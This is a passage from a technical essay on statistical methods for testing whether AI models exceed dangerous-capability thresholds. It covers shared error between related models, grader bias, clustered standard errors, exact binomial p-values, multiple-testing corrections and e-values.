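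Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the matching distinction for errors, between prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions drawn. For a fixed set of tasks, only prediction noise matters, and each model has its own. So if the runs are independent, b and Z are independent even when all the models attempt the same tasks.

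When a test is used to estimate performance on a wider population of tasks, the sampled tasks may happen to be easier than that population, and then every model scores too high. Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy tend to do similarly on individual questions, so such models share much of this error.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose this holds for 20 models, and any two models' chances on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. If each model answers every question once, the errors in two models' scores have a correlation of 0.17. With ten answers per question the correlation rises to 0.42, because averaging reduces the noise from randomness in the answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over siblings raises it further,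 to 0.62 between the average score of 19 siblings and the score of the twentieth model.

Suppose the developer tests whether the twentieth model's rate differs from 50%, using a prior centred on the siblings' average with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. The null hypothesis is true, but the 5% FAB test rejects it about 9% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to limit the claim to the fixed set of questions. Wang thinks this suits only cases where the particular questions matter, such as a driving test with published questions or a specific open problem. By that standard, it suits a developer who asks whether a model can break into one particular simulated network, but not one who asks about company networks in general.

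For the wider question, the developer can take the prior from the siblings' results on other, separately sampled tasks, provided the two sets of tasks don't derive from the same original questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used three versions of a set of school mathematics problems, all derived from the same 100 original questions. Qiu first split the problem templates within each version into two groups with no template in common, but at least 28 of the roughly 35 original questions behind the first group were also behind the second. A developer who borrows from other tasks could make the same mistake, but can avoid it by splitting the tasks by original question, as Qiu then did.

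If the siblings have attempted only the same tasks as the tested model, the developer can remove the shared part of the error with Hoff's method for correlated estimates. In the example, the developer takes the siblings' average distance from 50% and subtracts 0.42 times the tested model's distance. The developer has to estimate the 0.42 from question-level results, so the guarantee becomes approximate and needs a large sample of questions.

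### The same grader or environment

A biased grader distorts both the prior and the direct test. Suppose an automated grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in thirty. A model with a true success rate of 10% then appears to have a rate of 13%. With 40 attempts and a 10% threshold, the false-alarm rate of the ordinary one-sided test rises from 4% to 14%. With 400 attempts it is nearly 60%, because the larger sample makes the test more likely to detect the three-point difference the grader created.

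Good agreement between the grader and people does not rule this out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated tests on raw scores from language models acting as judges. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement with people was "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias stands out.

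Arawjo recommends having people grade a random subset of the results and correcting the rest with prediction-powered inference, the method that FAB-PPI extends. The accompanying software requires at least 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if the square of its correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if the square is below 0.2. If the developer also borrows from siblings and uses one set of human labels to correct every model's scores, any error in the correction becomes another source of shared noise. Labelling a separate set of transcripts for the model under test avoids this.

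A shared environment can also make models' errors dependent. An AI agent works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts. The Stanford AIMS Lab advises measuring the model and scaffold together, because the scaffold contributes substantially to the score. The effect of a consistently good or bad scaffold is then part of the true success rate. But if a tool server fails for one afternoon, every model that runs that afternoon gets a low score. Running the siblings on other days and on separately built copies of the environment makes their errors independent. The developer should also write down beforehand which logged faults make a run invalid, and apply that rule without looking at whether the run succeeded.

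A permanent flaw, such as a password left in a public file, is different because it raises the true success rate in that environment. The p-value may then be valid, but for an easier task than the one intended, and the only remedy is to repair the task.

### A contaminated prior can at most double the false-alarm rate

If Z has a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, dependence between b and Z can at most double the FAB test's nominal false-alarm rate, because the FAB p-value is never less than half the ordinary two-sided one. This holds for every b, however it was chosen, because one of the FAB p-value's two tails always starts at the observed z, and that tail alone is at least half the ordinary p-value. The FAB p-value can therefore be at or below α only when the ordinary p-value is at or below 2α, which happens with probability 2α under the null hypothesis. A 5% FAB test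 thus has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

An analyst who chooses b after seeing Z can reach this limit. Whenever |Z| exceeds 1.645, which happens 10% of the time, some b of the same sign brings the p-value to 0.05 or less. At Z = 1.7, for example, b = 0.85 is enough. Siblings that share only part of the noise do less harm, although the 9% in the example with 20 models is close to the limit.

A developer who can't establish independence, even approximately, should use the ordinary test. Testing the FAB p-value at 2.5% would also keep the false-alarm rate from exceeding 5%, but a FAB p-value of 0.025 or less implies an ordinary p-value of 0.05 or less, so this test never rejects a null hypothesis that the ordinary 5% test would keep.

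The limit on the false-alarm rate is lower for danger flags. When the score is above the threshold, the FAB p-value is at least as large as the ordinary one-sided p-value. The ordinary one-sided test would therefore also flag anything that a FAB test flags as dangerous at the 5% level, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% however much b depends on Z.

### A wrong standard error does more damage

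These limits assume that Z itself has the right distribution. If the developer underestimates the standard error, Z is too variable and the limits no longer hold.

The usual cause is treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent evidence about a wider population of tasks. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Some tasks suit it and others don't, so two attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Let the correlation between them be ρ = 0.3. With m attempts per task, the variance of the overall success rate is

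1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

times the variance for independent attempts. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. The 200 attempts are worth only about 54 independent ones, and the true standard error is √3.7 ≈ 1.92 times the naive one. A one-sided test with a nominal level of 5% flags the model when the naive Z exceeds 1.645, but that is now only 0.855 true standard errors above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is about 20%.

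In this situation, the false-alarm rate is 31% for the ordinary two-sided test and 27% for the FAB test with b = 1, both far above 10%. Making more attempts at the same tasks makes the test worse. With 50 attempts per task, the one-sided test has an error rate of 34% if the developer keeps using the naive formula.

If the claim concerns only these 20 tasks, the error is in the opposite direction. The differences between tasks are then fixed, so only variation between attempts at the same task adds uncertainty.

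| Claim under test | True variance, relative to the naive figure | False alarms of a nominal 5% one-sided test | Do siblings on the same tasks share noise with the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average success rate on these 20 tasks is at most 10% | 0.7 | 2.5% | No, if the runs are independent |
| The success rate on the wider population of tasks is at most 10% | 3.7 | 20% | Yes |

A correlation of 0.3 is just below the lowest value measured in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). The paper reports the share of variance that comes from differences between questions, which is the same quantity as the correlation. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 across models on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests the retrieval of facts from several documents. At 0.774, the false-alarm rate in the example would be 28%.

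Different questions can also be related. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, first treating the questions as independent and then allowing for groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, allowing for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large. With that ratio, a one-sided test that ignored the groups would have a false-alarm rate of about 29% instead of the nominal 5%. The ratio was 1.88 on a benchmark that translates each mathematics problem into several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test.

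Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For n questions with scores sᵢ and an average score s̄, it is the square root of

(naive standard error)² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If related questions tend to have the same outcome, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For repeated attempts at one task, the developer can simply average them and treat each task's average as a single observation.

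Both corrections need a fair number of groups. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the full benchmark's score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which has the same purpose as a clustered standard error, raised that share to 85%. Qiu also drew 40 tasks from a single repository in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Resampling whole repositories then gave intervals that never contained the full score, because one repository provides no information on how much repositories differ.

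Qiu therefore estimated the correlation from earlier results and used it to widen the ordinary intervals. For SWE-bench Verified, the estimate came from ten earlier AI systems. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic designs with few templates, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. The correction fell short for a harder measure, success in at least one of 16 attempts, where coverage was only 76% with 10 templates.

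This remedy borrows information about noise, so it has the same weakness as limma. The correlation within repositories ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the 129 systems in the SWE-bench data, and a system with an unusually high correlation would still get an interval that is too narrow. When the developer can choose the design, using more tasks and fewer attempts at each is safer. With ρ = 0.3, 100 tasks with two attempts each are equivalent to about 154 independent attempts, nearly three times as many as 20 tasks with ten attempts each.

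### Prompts that resemble one another

Often nobody has labelled which questions belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for hidden groups in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how strongly the prompts clustered, on a scale where 0.5 means no clustering and values near 1 mean strong clustering. All 15 scored above 0.6, and the highest, a set of world history questions, scored 0.896.

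They then ran two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, 25 times on each of four security tests from Garak, a tool that probes such models for weaknesses. Each test had 36 to 64 prompts. The statistical model groups similar prompts, gives each group a single success rate, and infers the number of groups from the data. It predicted results on held-out prompts with 4% to 73% less error than methods without groups. Its estimates imply that the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the estimated variance is too small by the same factors, a nominal 5% one-sided test has a false-alarm rate of 7% to 24%.

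However, better predictions do not guarantee a valid test. In a test that tries to make the model output control codes for a computer terminal, the plain success rate for Mamba was 31%, with an interval from 22% to 40%. The clustering method of Llewellyn and colleagues gave 26%, with an interval from 24% to 28%. This interval is narrower even though the method found fewer independent prompts, and it excludes the 20% they got when people did the grouping. The method gives every group equal weight and does not account for the groups being a sample from a larger population, so it suits a claim about a fixed list of attack types. For a p-value about attacks in general, the groups are useful mainly as input to a clustered standard error.

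### Small counts

The normal approximation fails with few attempts, even if they are independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. When the questions came in related groups, clustered standard errors did not bring coverage up to 95% in small samples.

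The usual formula for the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate, gives zero when a model fails every attempt. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails all five of five attempts 59% of the time. Z is then minus infinity, so a two-sided test would reject a true null hypothesis in most repetitions.

Calculating the standard error from the threshold rate avoids this. For a 10% threshold and 40 attempts, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points. But Z can still take only 41 values, and the false-alarm rate of the 5% FAB test depends on which of them lie beyond the cutoffs.

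| b | Actual false-alarm rate, 10 attempts | Actual false-alarm rate, 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 0 | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 4.2% |

This undermines the central step of the proof. With continuous data, the false-alarm rate is the same for every b, so it doesn't matter how often each b occurs. With counts, the rate varies with b, so the average false-alarm rate depends on the distribution of b, which in turn depends on the siblings' true rates and the pooling model.

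The developer can repair the proof by replacing the normal probabilities with exact binomial ones:

1. Compute b from the siblings, as before.
2. Rank all possible numbers of successes by |z + b/2|, the distance that the FAB test uses.
3. Add up the binomial probabilities, at the threshold rate, of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the observed one.

For each fixed b, this p-value falls at or below any level u with probability at most u. Averaging over b preserves this bound, whatever the distribution of b. The guarantee is now an inequality, but it holds for any number of attempts and any pooling model, as long as b is independent of the direct data.

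In the earlier example of 8 successes in 40 attempts, with a threshold of 10% and b = 1, the normal formula gives a p-value of 0.018 and the exact method gives 0.042. With b = 0, the figures are 0.035 and 0.057. Borrowing still lowers the two-sided test's p-value here, but the normal formula makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Exact methods are conservative. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary, so they prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation for success rates, or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior. However, they averaged coverage over true rates drawn from a uniform distribution, so their results don't establish 95% coverage at each rate. A developer who needs a guarantee for one model near a 10% threshold has good reason to accept the exact interval's extra width.

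The exact calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Unequal difficulty does little harm if the set of tasks is fixed. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that unequal chances make high totals less likely than the binomial distribution implies, provided that the cutoff is at least one success above the expected number. To draw conclusions about a wider population of tasks, the developer can choose one attempt at random from each task and discard the others. The number of successes then has an exact binomial distribution if the tasks are independent draws from that population. Discarding attempts reduces the test's power. With 20 tasks, the one-sided test detects a true rate of 20% only 37% of the time, even if the developer has 200 attempts on file.

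### Choices made after seeing the results

An analyst who tries many pooling models and reports the smallest p-value loses the exact guarantee. The false-positive rate of a 5% FAB test still cannot exceed 10% if Z is otherwise sound, because each of those p-values is at least half the ordinary one. To keep the exact guarantee, the analyst can compare any number of pooling models on the other AI models' results and choose one before looking at the case under test.

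Choosing the direct data after seeing the results has no such limit. If a developer runs ten independent sets of tasks and reports only the one with the highest score, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. Dropping tasks that the model failed, changing graders, or moving the threshold has a similar effect. So does adding attempts until the p-value is small enough, although methods exist for testing repeatedly as data accumulate.

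Selecting tasks by the siblings' results is safer for a claim about the selected tasks alone, if the runs are independent, but it can make a claim about a wider population very unreliable. Suppose the model under test succeeds 18% of the time on easy tasks and 2% of the time on hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. Its overall success rate is 10%, exactly at the threshold. If the siblings solved only the easy kind of task and the developer keeps only that kind, the model gets at least eight successes in 40 attempts 43% of the time.

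To prevent this, the developer can draw the tasks at random and write down the threshold, grader, number of attempts and rules for excluding runs before any model attempts the tasks. If the results suggest a better set of tasks, the developer can still use it, but should compute the p-value from new attempts. For a claim about a wider population of tasks, the tasks should also be newly drawn.

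## Controlling false alarms across the whole set of tests

If each of 200 tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, the developer can still expect up to ten false alarms. Several standard procedures take a list of valid p-values and limit either the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of any false alarm, or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. Pooling complicates their use because it makes the p-values depend on one another. But across many tests, pooling can also increase the power to flag danger, which it cannot do for a single one-sided test.

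### Three procedures on one list

Suppose an AI model attempts ten tasks. The table lists the six smallest p-values, and the other four are 0.25, 0.41, 0.63 and 0.88. Without correction, testing each task at the 5% level flags five of them.

| Rank k | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
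| 2 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |

The Bonferroni procedure divides α by the number of tests m and flags every task with a p-value of at most α/m. Here that threshold is 0.005, and one task meets it. However the tests depend on one another, the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most m × α/m = α. Holm's refinement sets the flagged task aside and tests the other nine at 0.05/9 ≈ 0.0056. It never flags fewer tasks than Bonferroni, and here it flags the same one.

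The Simes procedure tests the single claim that all ten null hypotheses are true. Its p-value is the smallest value of m × p₍ₖ₎/k, where m is the number of tests and p₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest p-value. Here that is 10 × 0.014/4 = 0.035, so the developer can conclude that the model exceeds the threshold on at least one task, but not which one.

Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate, and a procedure to control it, in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995). The procedure (BH) finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value, p₍ₖ₎, is at most kα/m, then flags the k tasks with the smallest p-values. If the developer flagged every task with a p-value at or below 0.014, ten true null hypotheses would produce at most 0.14 false alarms on average, or 3.5% of the four flags. Flagging the fifth task would raise that percentage to 0.30/5 = 6%, which is above α, so BH stops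 at four. It flags the second task even though that task's p-value, 0.011, is above its own cutoff.

With 200 tests, the choice of correction greatly affects how many dangerous pairs are caught. In the earlier example, 20 of the 200 model-task pairs are dangerous, with a true success rate of 30%. The rest are exactly at the 10% threshold, and each pair has 40 attempts. An uncorrected test requires eight successes to flag a pair and catches 94% of the dangerous ones. Bonferroni requires 13 and catches 42%. If the pairs' results are independent, BH usually requires 11 and catches about 70%.

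Adding easy tests to the list can make BH produce more false flags among the other tests. Suppose the developer adds 100 tests that are certain to produce correct flags. BH then usually flags an original pair at nine successes instead of 11, and the expected number of false flags rises from about 0.3 to nearly 3. The false discovery rate is still under 5%, because the false flags are a small share of a total that now includes the 100 correct ones. A developer who may halt work on a particular model because of a flag should therefore leave out tasks that every model can do, or use Bonferroni.

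### Why the p-values depend on each other

The leave-one-out algorithm uses each model's results to set the other models' priors, so FAB p-values can depend on each other even if the raw results do not. Suppose two models have independent results, both null hypotheses are true, and each model's b equals the other model's Z. Each p-value is at or below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time. If the p-values were independent, both would be at or below 0.05 in 0.25% of repetitions, but this happens in 0.50%. The rate is higher because when both models score high by chance, each score shifts the other model's prior upwards, and both p-values shrink.

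Hoff describes FAB p-values as "dependent by construction" and urges caution with procedures that need independence. Bonferroni and Holm do not need it. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that BH still controls the false discovery rate under a certain kind of positive dependence. Roughly, this means that a smaller p-value for a true null hypothesis never makes the other p-values tend to be larger.

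Hoff expects FAB p-values to be positively dependent in most applications, and expects BH to keep the false discovery rate roughly at its target. McCormack and Hoff also expect BH to be "approximately valid" for their test of several coefficients, but leave control of the false discovery rate for further study. They add that the test may have little power with a Bonferroni correction.

The condition that Benjamini and Yekutieli proved sufficient for BH can fail. Suppose most of a family scores well above the null value, model A is exactly at it, and model B is well below. If A gets a lucky high score, its p-value shrinks. That score also raises the prior mean for B, so B's low score gets a larger p-value. Because the two p-values move in opposite directions, the theorem does not apply. Nobody has proved that BH works with these p-values, although it stayed below its target in Hoff's simulation.

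*E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas, 2022) collects the known upper limits on the false discovery rate of BH. For BH at the 5% level, with 180 true null hypotheses among 200 tests, the limit is 4.5% under positive dependence, about 18% if only the p-values of the true null hypotheses are positively dependent among themselves, and about 26% under arbitrary dependence.

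The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) removes the problem by running BH at a stricter level, α divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

This sum is 2.9 for ten tests and 5.9 for 200, so BY uses a level of 1.7% or 0.85%, respectively, instead of 5%. On the list of ten p-values, it flags nothing, while Bonferroni flags one task. With 200 tests, BY's cutoff is more lenient than Bonferroni's only when it flags at least six tests. In the example with 20 dangerous pairs, BY usually requires 12 successes and catches about 55% of those pairs, so protecting against dependence lowers power by about 15 percentage points.

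A developer can avoid this drawback by taking the priors only from older models that are not on the current list. Once the older results are fixed, so is every b. If the new raw results are independent, the new p-values are too, and BH keeps its guarantee. However, the new models then cannot inform one another's priors, which is a disadvantage when a new generation differs from the old.

### Spending the error budget where danger is likelier

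For danger flags, the developer can use ordinary one-sided p-values, which are independent whenever the raw results are. The developer can then use the related results to set the cutoffs. Bonferroni gives each of 200 tests an equal share of the permitted 5%, but its proof does not require equal shares.

Let each test j have a weight wⱼ of zero or more, with the weights averaging 1. Weighted Bonferroni flags pair j when

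pⱼ ≤ wⱼα/m.

If the weights are fixed in advance, each true null hypothesis produces a false alarm with probability at most wⱼα/m. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore at most

(α/m) · Σ wⱼ = (α/m) · m = α.

The proof does not assume that the weights are good. If they favour the wrong pairs, the limit still holds and the tests only lose power. Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, showed that BH can also use weights, by replacing each pⱼ with pⱼ/wⱼ. They found that poor weights reduce power only slightly, as long as no weight is too large.

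Suppose the siblings' results make 30 of the 200 pairs look suspicious. The developer gives each of these a weight of 6 and each of the other 170 a weight of about 0.12.

| Pair | Weight | Successes needed in 40 attempts | Power at a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair, equal weights | 1 | 13 | 42% |
| Relatives look dangerous | 6 | 11 | 69% |
| Relatives look safe | 0.12 | 14 | 30% |

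These weights raise average power if the 30 suspicious pairs include at least a third of the dangerous ones. Thirty pairs picked at random would include 15% of the dangerous ones on average, so the siblings' results have to be informative, but only moderately.

Weighting lowers the chance of catching the dangerous model with harmless relatives from 42% to 30%. A minimum weight limits this loss. If every pair gets a weight of at least 0.5, the 30 suspicious pairs can still have a weight of 3.8 each. They then need 12 successes, which gives 56% power, and the other pairs still need 13. Those other pairs lose no power here only because successes come in whole numbers, but in general a minimum weight keeps their loss small.

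Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, derived the best weights for normal data. If pair j is truly ξ standard errors above the threshold, the optimal rule flags it when Z exceeds ξ/2 + c/ξ, where c is chosen so that the weights average 1. When c is positive, this cutoff is lowest for moderate values of ξ. The rule gives little weight to a model far above the threshold, which will be caught anyway, or to one barely above it, which will probably be missed at any cutoff the false-alarm limit allows.

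Because ξ is unknown, Roeder and Wasserman also examined what happens when the weights are wrong. If a few tests get large weights and the rest keep weights close to 1, guessing correctly gains far more power than guessing wrongly loses. In an artificial genetic data set with 20 weak signals among 100,000 tests, plain Bonferroni found two signals. It found five when 5% of the tests, chosen based on a separate kind of genetic evidence, got ten times the weight of the others.

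### Learning the weights from the same tests

Weights estimated from data are random. The proof still works if each weight Wⱼ is independent of its own p-value, because then

P(pⱼ ≤ Wⱼα/m) = E[P(pⱼ ≤ Wⱼα/m | Wⱼ)] ≤ E[Wⱼ] · α/m.

If the weights average 1, the false-alarm probabilities for the true null hypotheses sum to at most α. As with the FAB p-value, the bound holds for every possible weight, so it also holds on average over the weights.

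The developer has to make the weights average 1, and this step can make a weight depend on its own pair's p-value even if it was first computed only from the other pairs' results. Suppose a developer tests two models and believes that at most one is dangerous. The developer sets each model's provisional weight from the other model's p-value alone, giving 0 if that p-value is at or below 0.05 and 1 otherwise. If model 1 has a p-value of 0.04 and model 2 has one of 0.60, the provisional weights are 1 and 0, and dividing by their average turns them into 2 and 0. The developer therefore tests model 1 at 2 × 2.5% = 5% and flags it.

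Normalising has doubled model 1's weight because its own p-value was small. If the two results are independent, both null hypotheses are true and the developer resets the weights to 1 when both are zero, the family-wise error rate is 9.7% instead of 5%. The proof covers neither this rule nor the more natural one, which raises a model's weight when its siblings look dangerous. The more natural rule tends to err on the side of fewer false alarms, because a lucky high score raises the other models' provisional weights and so lowers the lucky model's share.

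Weights based only on older models avoid the problem, since normalising them involves none of the current p-values. For weights learned from the current tests, Ignatiadis and Huber (2017), in *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing*, repaired the proof by splitting the tests into groups called folds. They call the method independent hypothesis weighting. For 20 AI models on ten fixed tasks, with independent runs, it could work as follows:

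1. Split the models into four folds of five, keeping all ten tests of a model in the same fold.
2. For each fold, use the p-values of the other 15 models to learn how the weight should depend on known characteristics, such as the task and the model's size.
3. Apply this rule to the 50 tests in the fold, and divide the resulting weights by their average within the fold.
4. Run weighted Bonferroni or weighted BY on all 200 tests.

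Every weight in a fold, including the average in the third step, now comes from the other folds' p-values and the known characteristics. Both are independent of each true null's p-value if the folds are independent of one another and the characteristics carry no information about random variation in the test. Ignatiadis and Huber prove that the error limits then hold exactly for any number of tests and any method of learning the weights. Tests within a fold may depend on each other in any way. Ignatiadis and Huber choose the weights using a model of how p-values vary with the characteristics, but the error limits hold even if that model is wrong.

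Because the weights average 1 within each fold, error budget cannot move between folds. If one fold contained only large, capable models, its 50 suspicious tests would share a quarter of the 5%, while the budget in the harmless models' folds would go to tests unlikely to find anything. The developer should therefore put models of different sizes in every fold.

Ignatiadis and Huber give an example in which weighted BH with learned weights exceeds its target false discovery rate. To prevent this, they set a fixed cutoff τ, replace every p-value at or below τ with zero while learning the weights, and never flag a test with a p-value above τ. The proof for this version requires independence within the folds as well as between them.

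### Betting on a particular danger level

An e-value is a different measure of evidence, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. An e-value can be read as the payoff when a developer stakes one unit against the null hypothesis at fair or unfavourable odds. If the hypothesis is true, the developer should not expect to gain, so a large gain is a reason to doubt it.

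The simplest e-value for a success rate is a likelihood ratio. Suppose related models suggest that the model under test, if it is dangerous, succeeds at a rate q. With x successes in 40 attempts and a threshold of 10%, the e-value is

E = (q/0.1)^x · ((1 − q)/0.9)^(40−x).

For 8 successes and q = 20%, E is about 5.9, so the result is 5.9 times as probable at 20% as at 10%. If q is set to 40% based on the related models, E is only about 0.15, so the same result is much less probable at 40% than at 10%.

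Both are valid e-values. When the true rate is exactly 10%, the binomial probabilities cancel the denominators of the ratio, which leaves

Σ C(40, x) · q^x · (1 − q)^(40−x) = 1.

The sum is 1 for any q, because it adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with rate q. When the true rate is some lower value r, the expected value is

[r · q/0.1 + (1 − r) · (1 − q)/0.9]^40.

The expression in brackets equals 1 at r = 0.1 and falls as r falls, if q is above 0.1. So a wrong guess about q does not affect validity, and q can be random if it is independent of the model's own attempts.

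However, the guess must be above the threshold. If the developer guessed 4% based on harmless siblings, the expected value at a true rate of 5% would be 3.7. The developer may use the siblings' results to estimate how dangerous the model would be if it were dangerous, but not to decide whether it is dangerous.

To test with one e-value, the developer flags the model when E is at least 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20.

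| Test | Value after 8 successes | Successes needed for a flag | Power at a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-sided test | p = 0.042 | 8 | 94% |
| E-value, siblings suggest 12% | 2.1 | 20 | 0.6% |
| E-value, siblings suggest 20% | 5.9 | 10 | 80% |
| E-value, siblings suggest 40% | 0.15 | 11 | 69% |

For one test with a fixed number of attempts, the e-value is clearly worse. It is also sensitive to the guess, especially when the guess is just above the threshold. Averaging the e-values for several guesses protects against this. The average of valid e-values is also valid, and with two guesses it is at least half the larger e-value.

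E-values can also serve as weights that need no normalising. Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas prove that if a p-value P and an e-value E for the same null hypothesis are independent, then P/E (capped at 1) is a valid p-value. They show that the same division works in standard procedures for many tests. The e-value must concern the same model and task, so it can come from an earlier batch of this model's attempts but not from a sibling's results. A dangerous sibling would have a huge e-value even if the model under test were harmless, so evidence from siblings still needs weights with a fixed total.

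### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A p-value assumes that the developer fixed the number of attempts in advance. Suppose a developer instead calculates the p-value after every attempt, up to 40, and stops once it is 0.05 or less. If the true rate is 10%, the developer will raise a false alarm about 12% of the time.

The likelihood ratio E allows such checking. With q = 20%, each success multiplies E by 2 and each failure by 8/9. At a true rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. The expected value of E is therefore at most 1 whenever the developer stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. Ville's inequality implies that the probability of E ever reaching 20, over any number of attempts, is at most 5%.

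A developer with 8 successes in 40 attempts and an e-value of 5.9 can therefore continue testing. If the next 20 attempts include five successes, they multiply the e-value by about 5.5, giving 32, enough for a flag. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, argue that this is a main reason to report e-values when later experiments will follow up earlier ones. A p-value of 0.1 is hard to combine with data collected because of it.

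### E-values for the whole list

Wang and Ramdas adapted BH to e-values. Their procedure, e-BH, ranks the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(kα), and flags the top k. For ten tests at 5%, the cutoffs are 200, 100, 67, 50, 40 and so on. If the five largest e-values were 240, 90, 75, 52 and 12, e-BH would flag the top four.

The proof takes three lines. Let R be the number of flags. Every flagged pair has an e-value of at least m/(αR), which means that 1/R is at most αEⱼ/m. The share of false flags is the sum of 1/R over the flagged true nulls, so it is at most

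(α/m) · Σ Eⱼ, summed over all true null hypotheses.

Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most α times the proportion of true nulls. This bound also holds when the tests are dependent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are independent. Each model's results can help set q for the other models, provided that each model's q is independent of that model's own attempts. Noise that a model shares with its siblings would violate this condition.

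Small violations do limited harm. If the expected values were as high as 1.2 instead of 1, Wang and Ramdas's bound would rise from 5% to 6%. They know of no equally simple result for BH. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the proof needs only the sum of the true nulls' expected e-values to be at most m, so one of these expected values may exceed 1 as long as the sum stays within that limit.

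Controlling false alarms this way reduces power. In the example with 200 tests and 20 dangerous pairs at a true rate of 30%, e-BH performs as follows when the developer uses the same q for every pair.

| Rate suggested by related models | Successes usually needed | Dangerous pairs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 or 15 | under 30% |
| 30% | 12 | about 55% |
| 40% | 13 | 42% |

e-BH does about as well as BY when the guess is right, but it can do worse than Bonferroni when the guess is poor. BY also tolerates any dependence and needs no guess. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below its target, and that the lost power has greatly hindered its use. If the analyst knows the distribution of the e-values under the null hypothesis, Wang and Ramdas recover some of the power by multiplying the e-values by a factor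 that depends on that distribution. They describe factors between 1.3 and 10 as common in simple settings.

If the number of attempts is fixed, the developer has little reason to prefer e-BH. It is more useful when the developer decides during testing which pairs get more attempts. For example, a developer could start with five attempts for each of the 200 pairs, then concentrate on those whose e-values are growing. Every decision would depend on all the results so far, so the e-values would depend on each other in complicated ways. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that e-BH still controls the false discovery rate in this case, whenever the developer stops. The developer can then use the attempts saved on clearly harmless pairs to test the doubtful ones, which may make up for some of the power lost by using e-values.

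## Simulations in which the truth is known

Simulations can answer, for particular cases, some practical questions that the proofs for FAB p-values leave open. Nobody has proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) still controls the false discovery rate when it uses these p-values. The results for success-or-failure data hold only in large samples, and the proofs do not establish how much power a developer gains when the pooling model is wrong. In a simulation, the analyst picks the true values and generates artificial data from them many times. Because the analyst knows which null hypotheses are true, they can count the false alarms.

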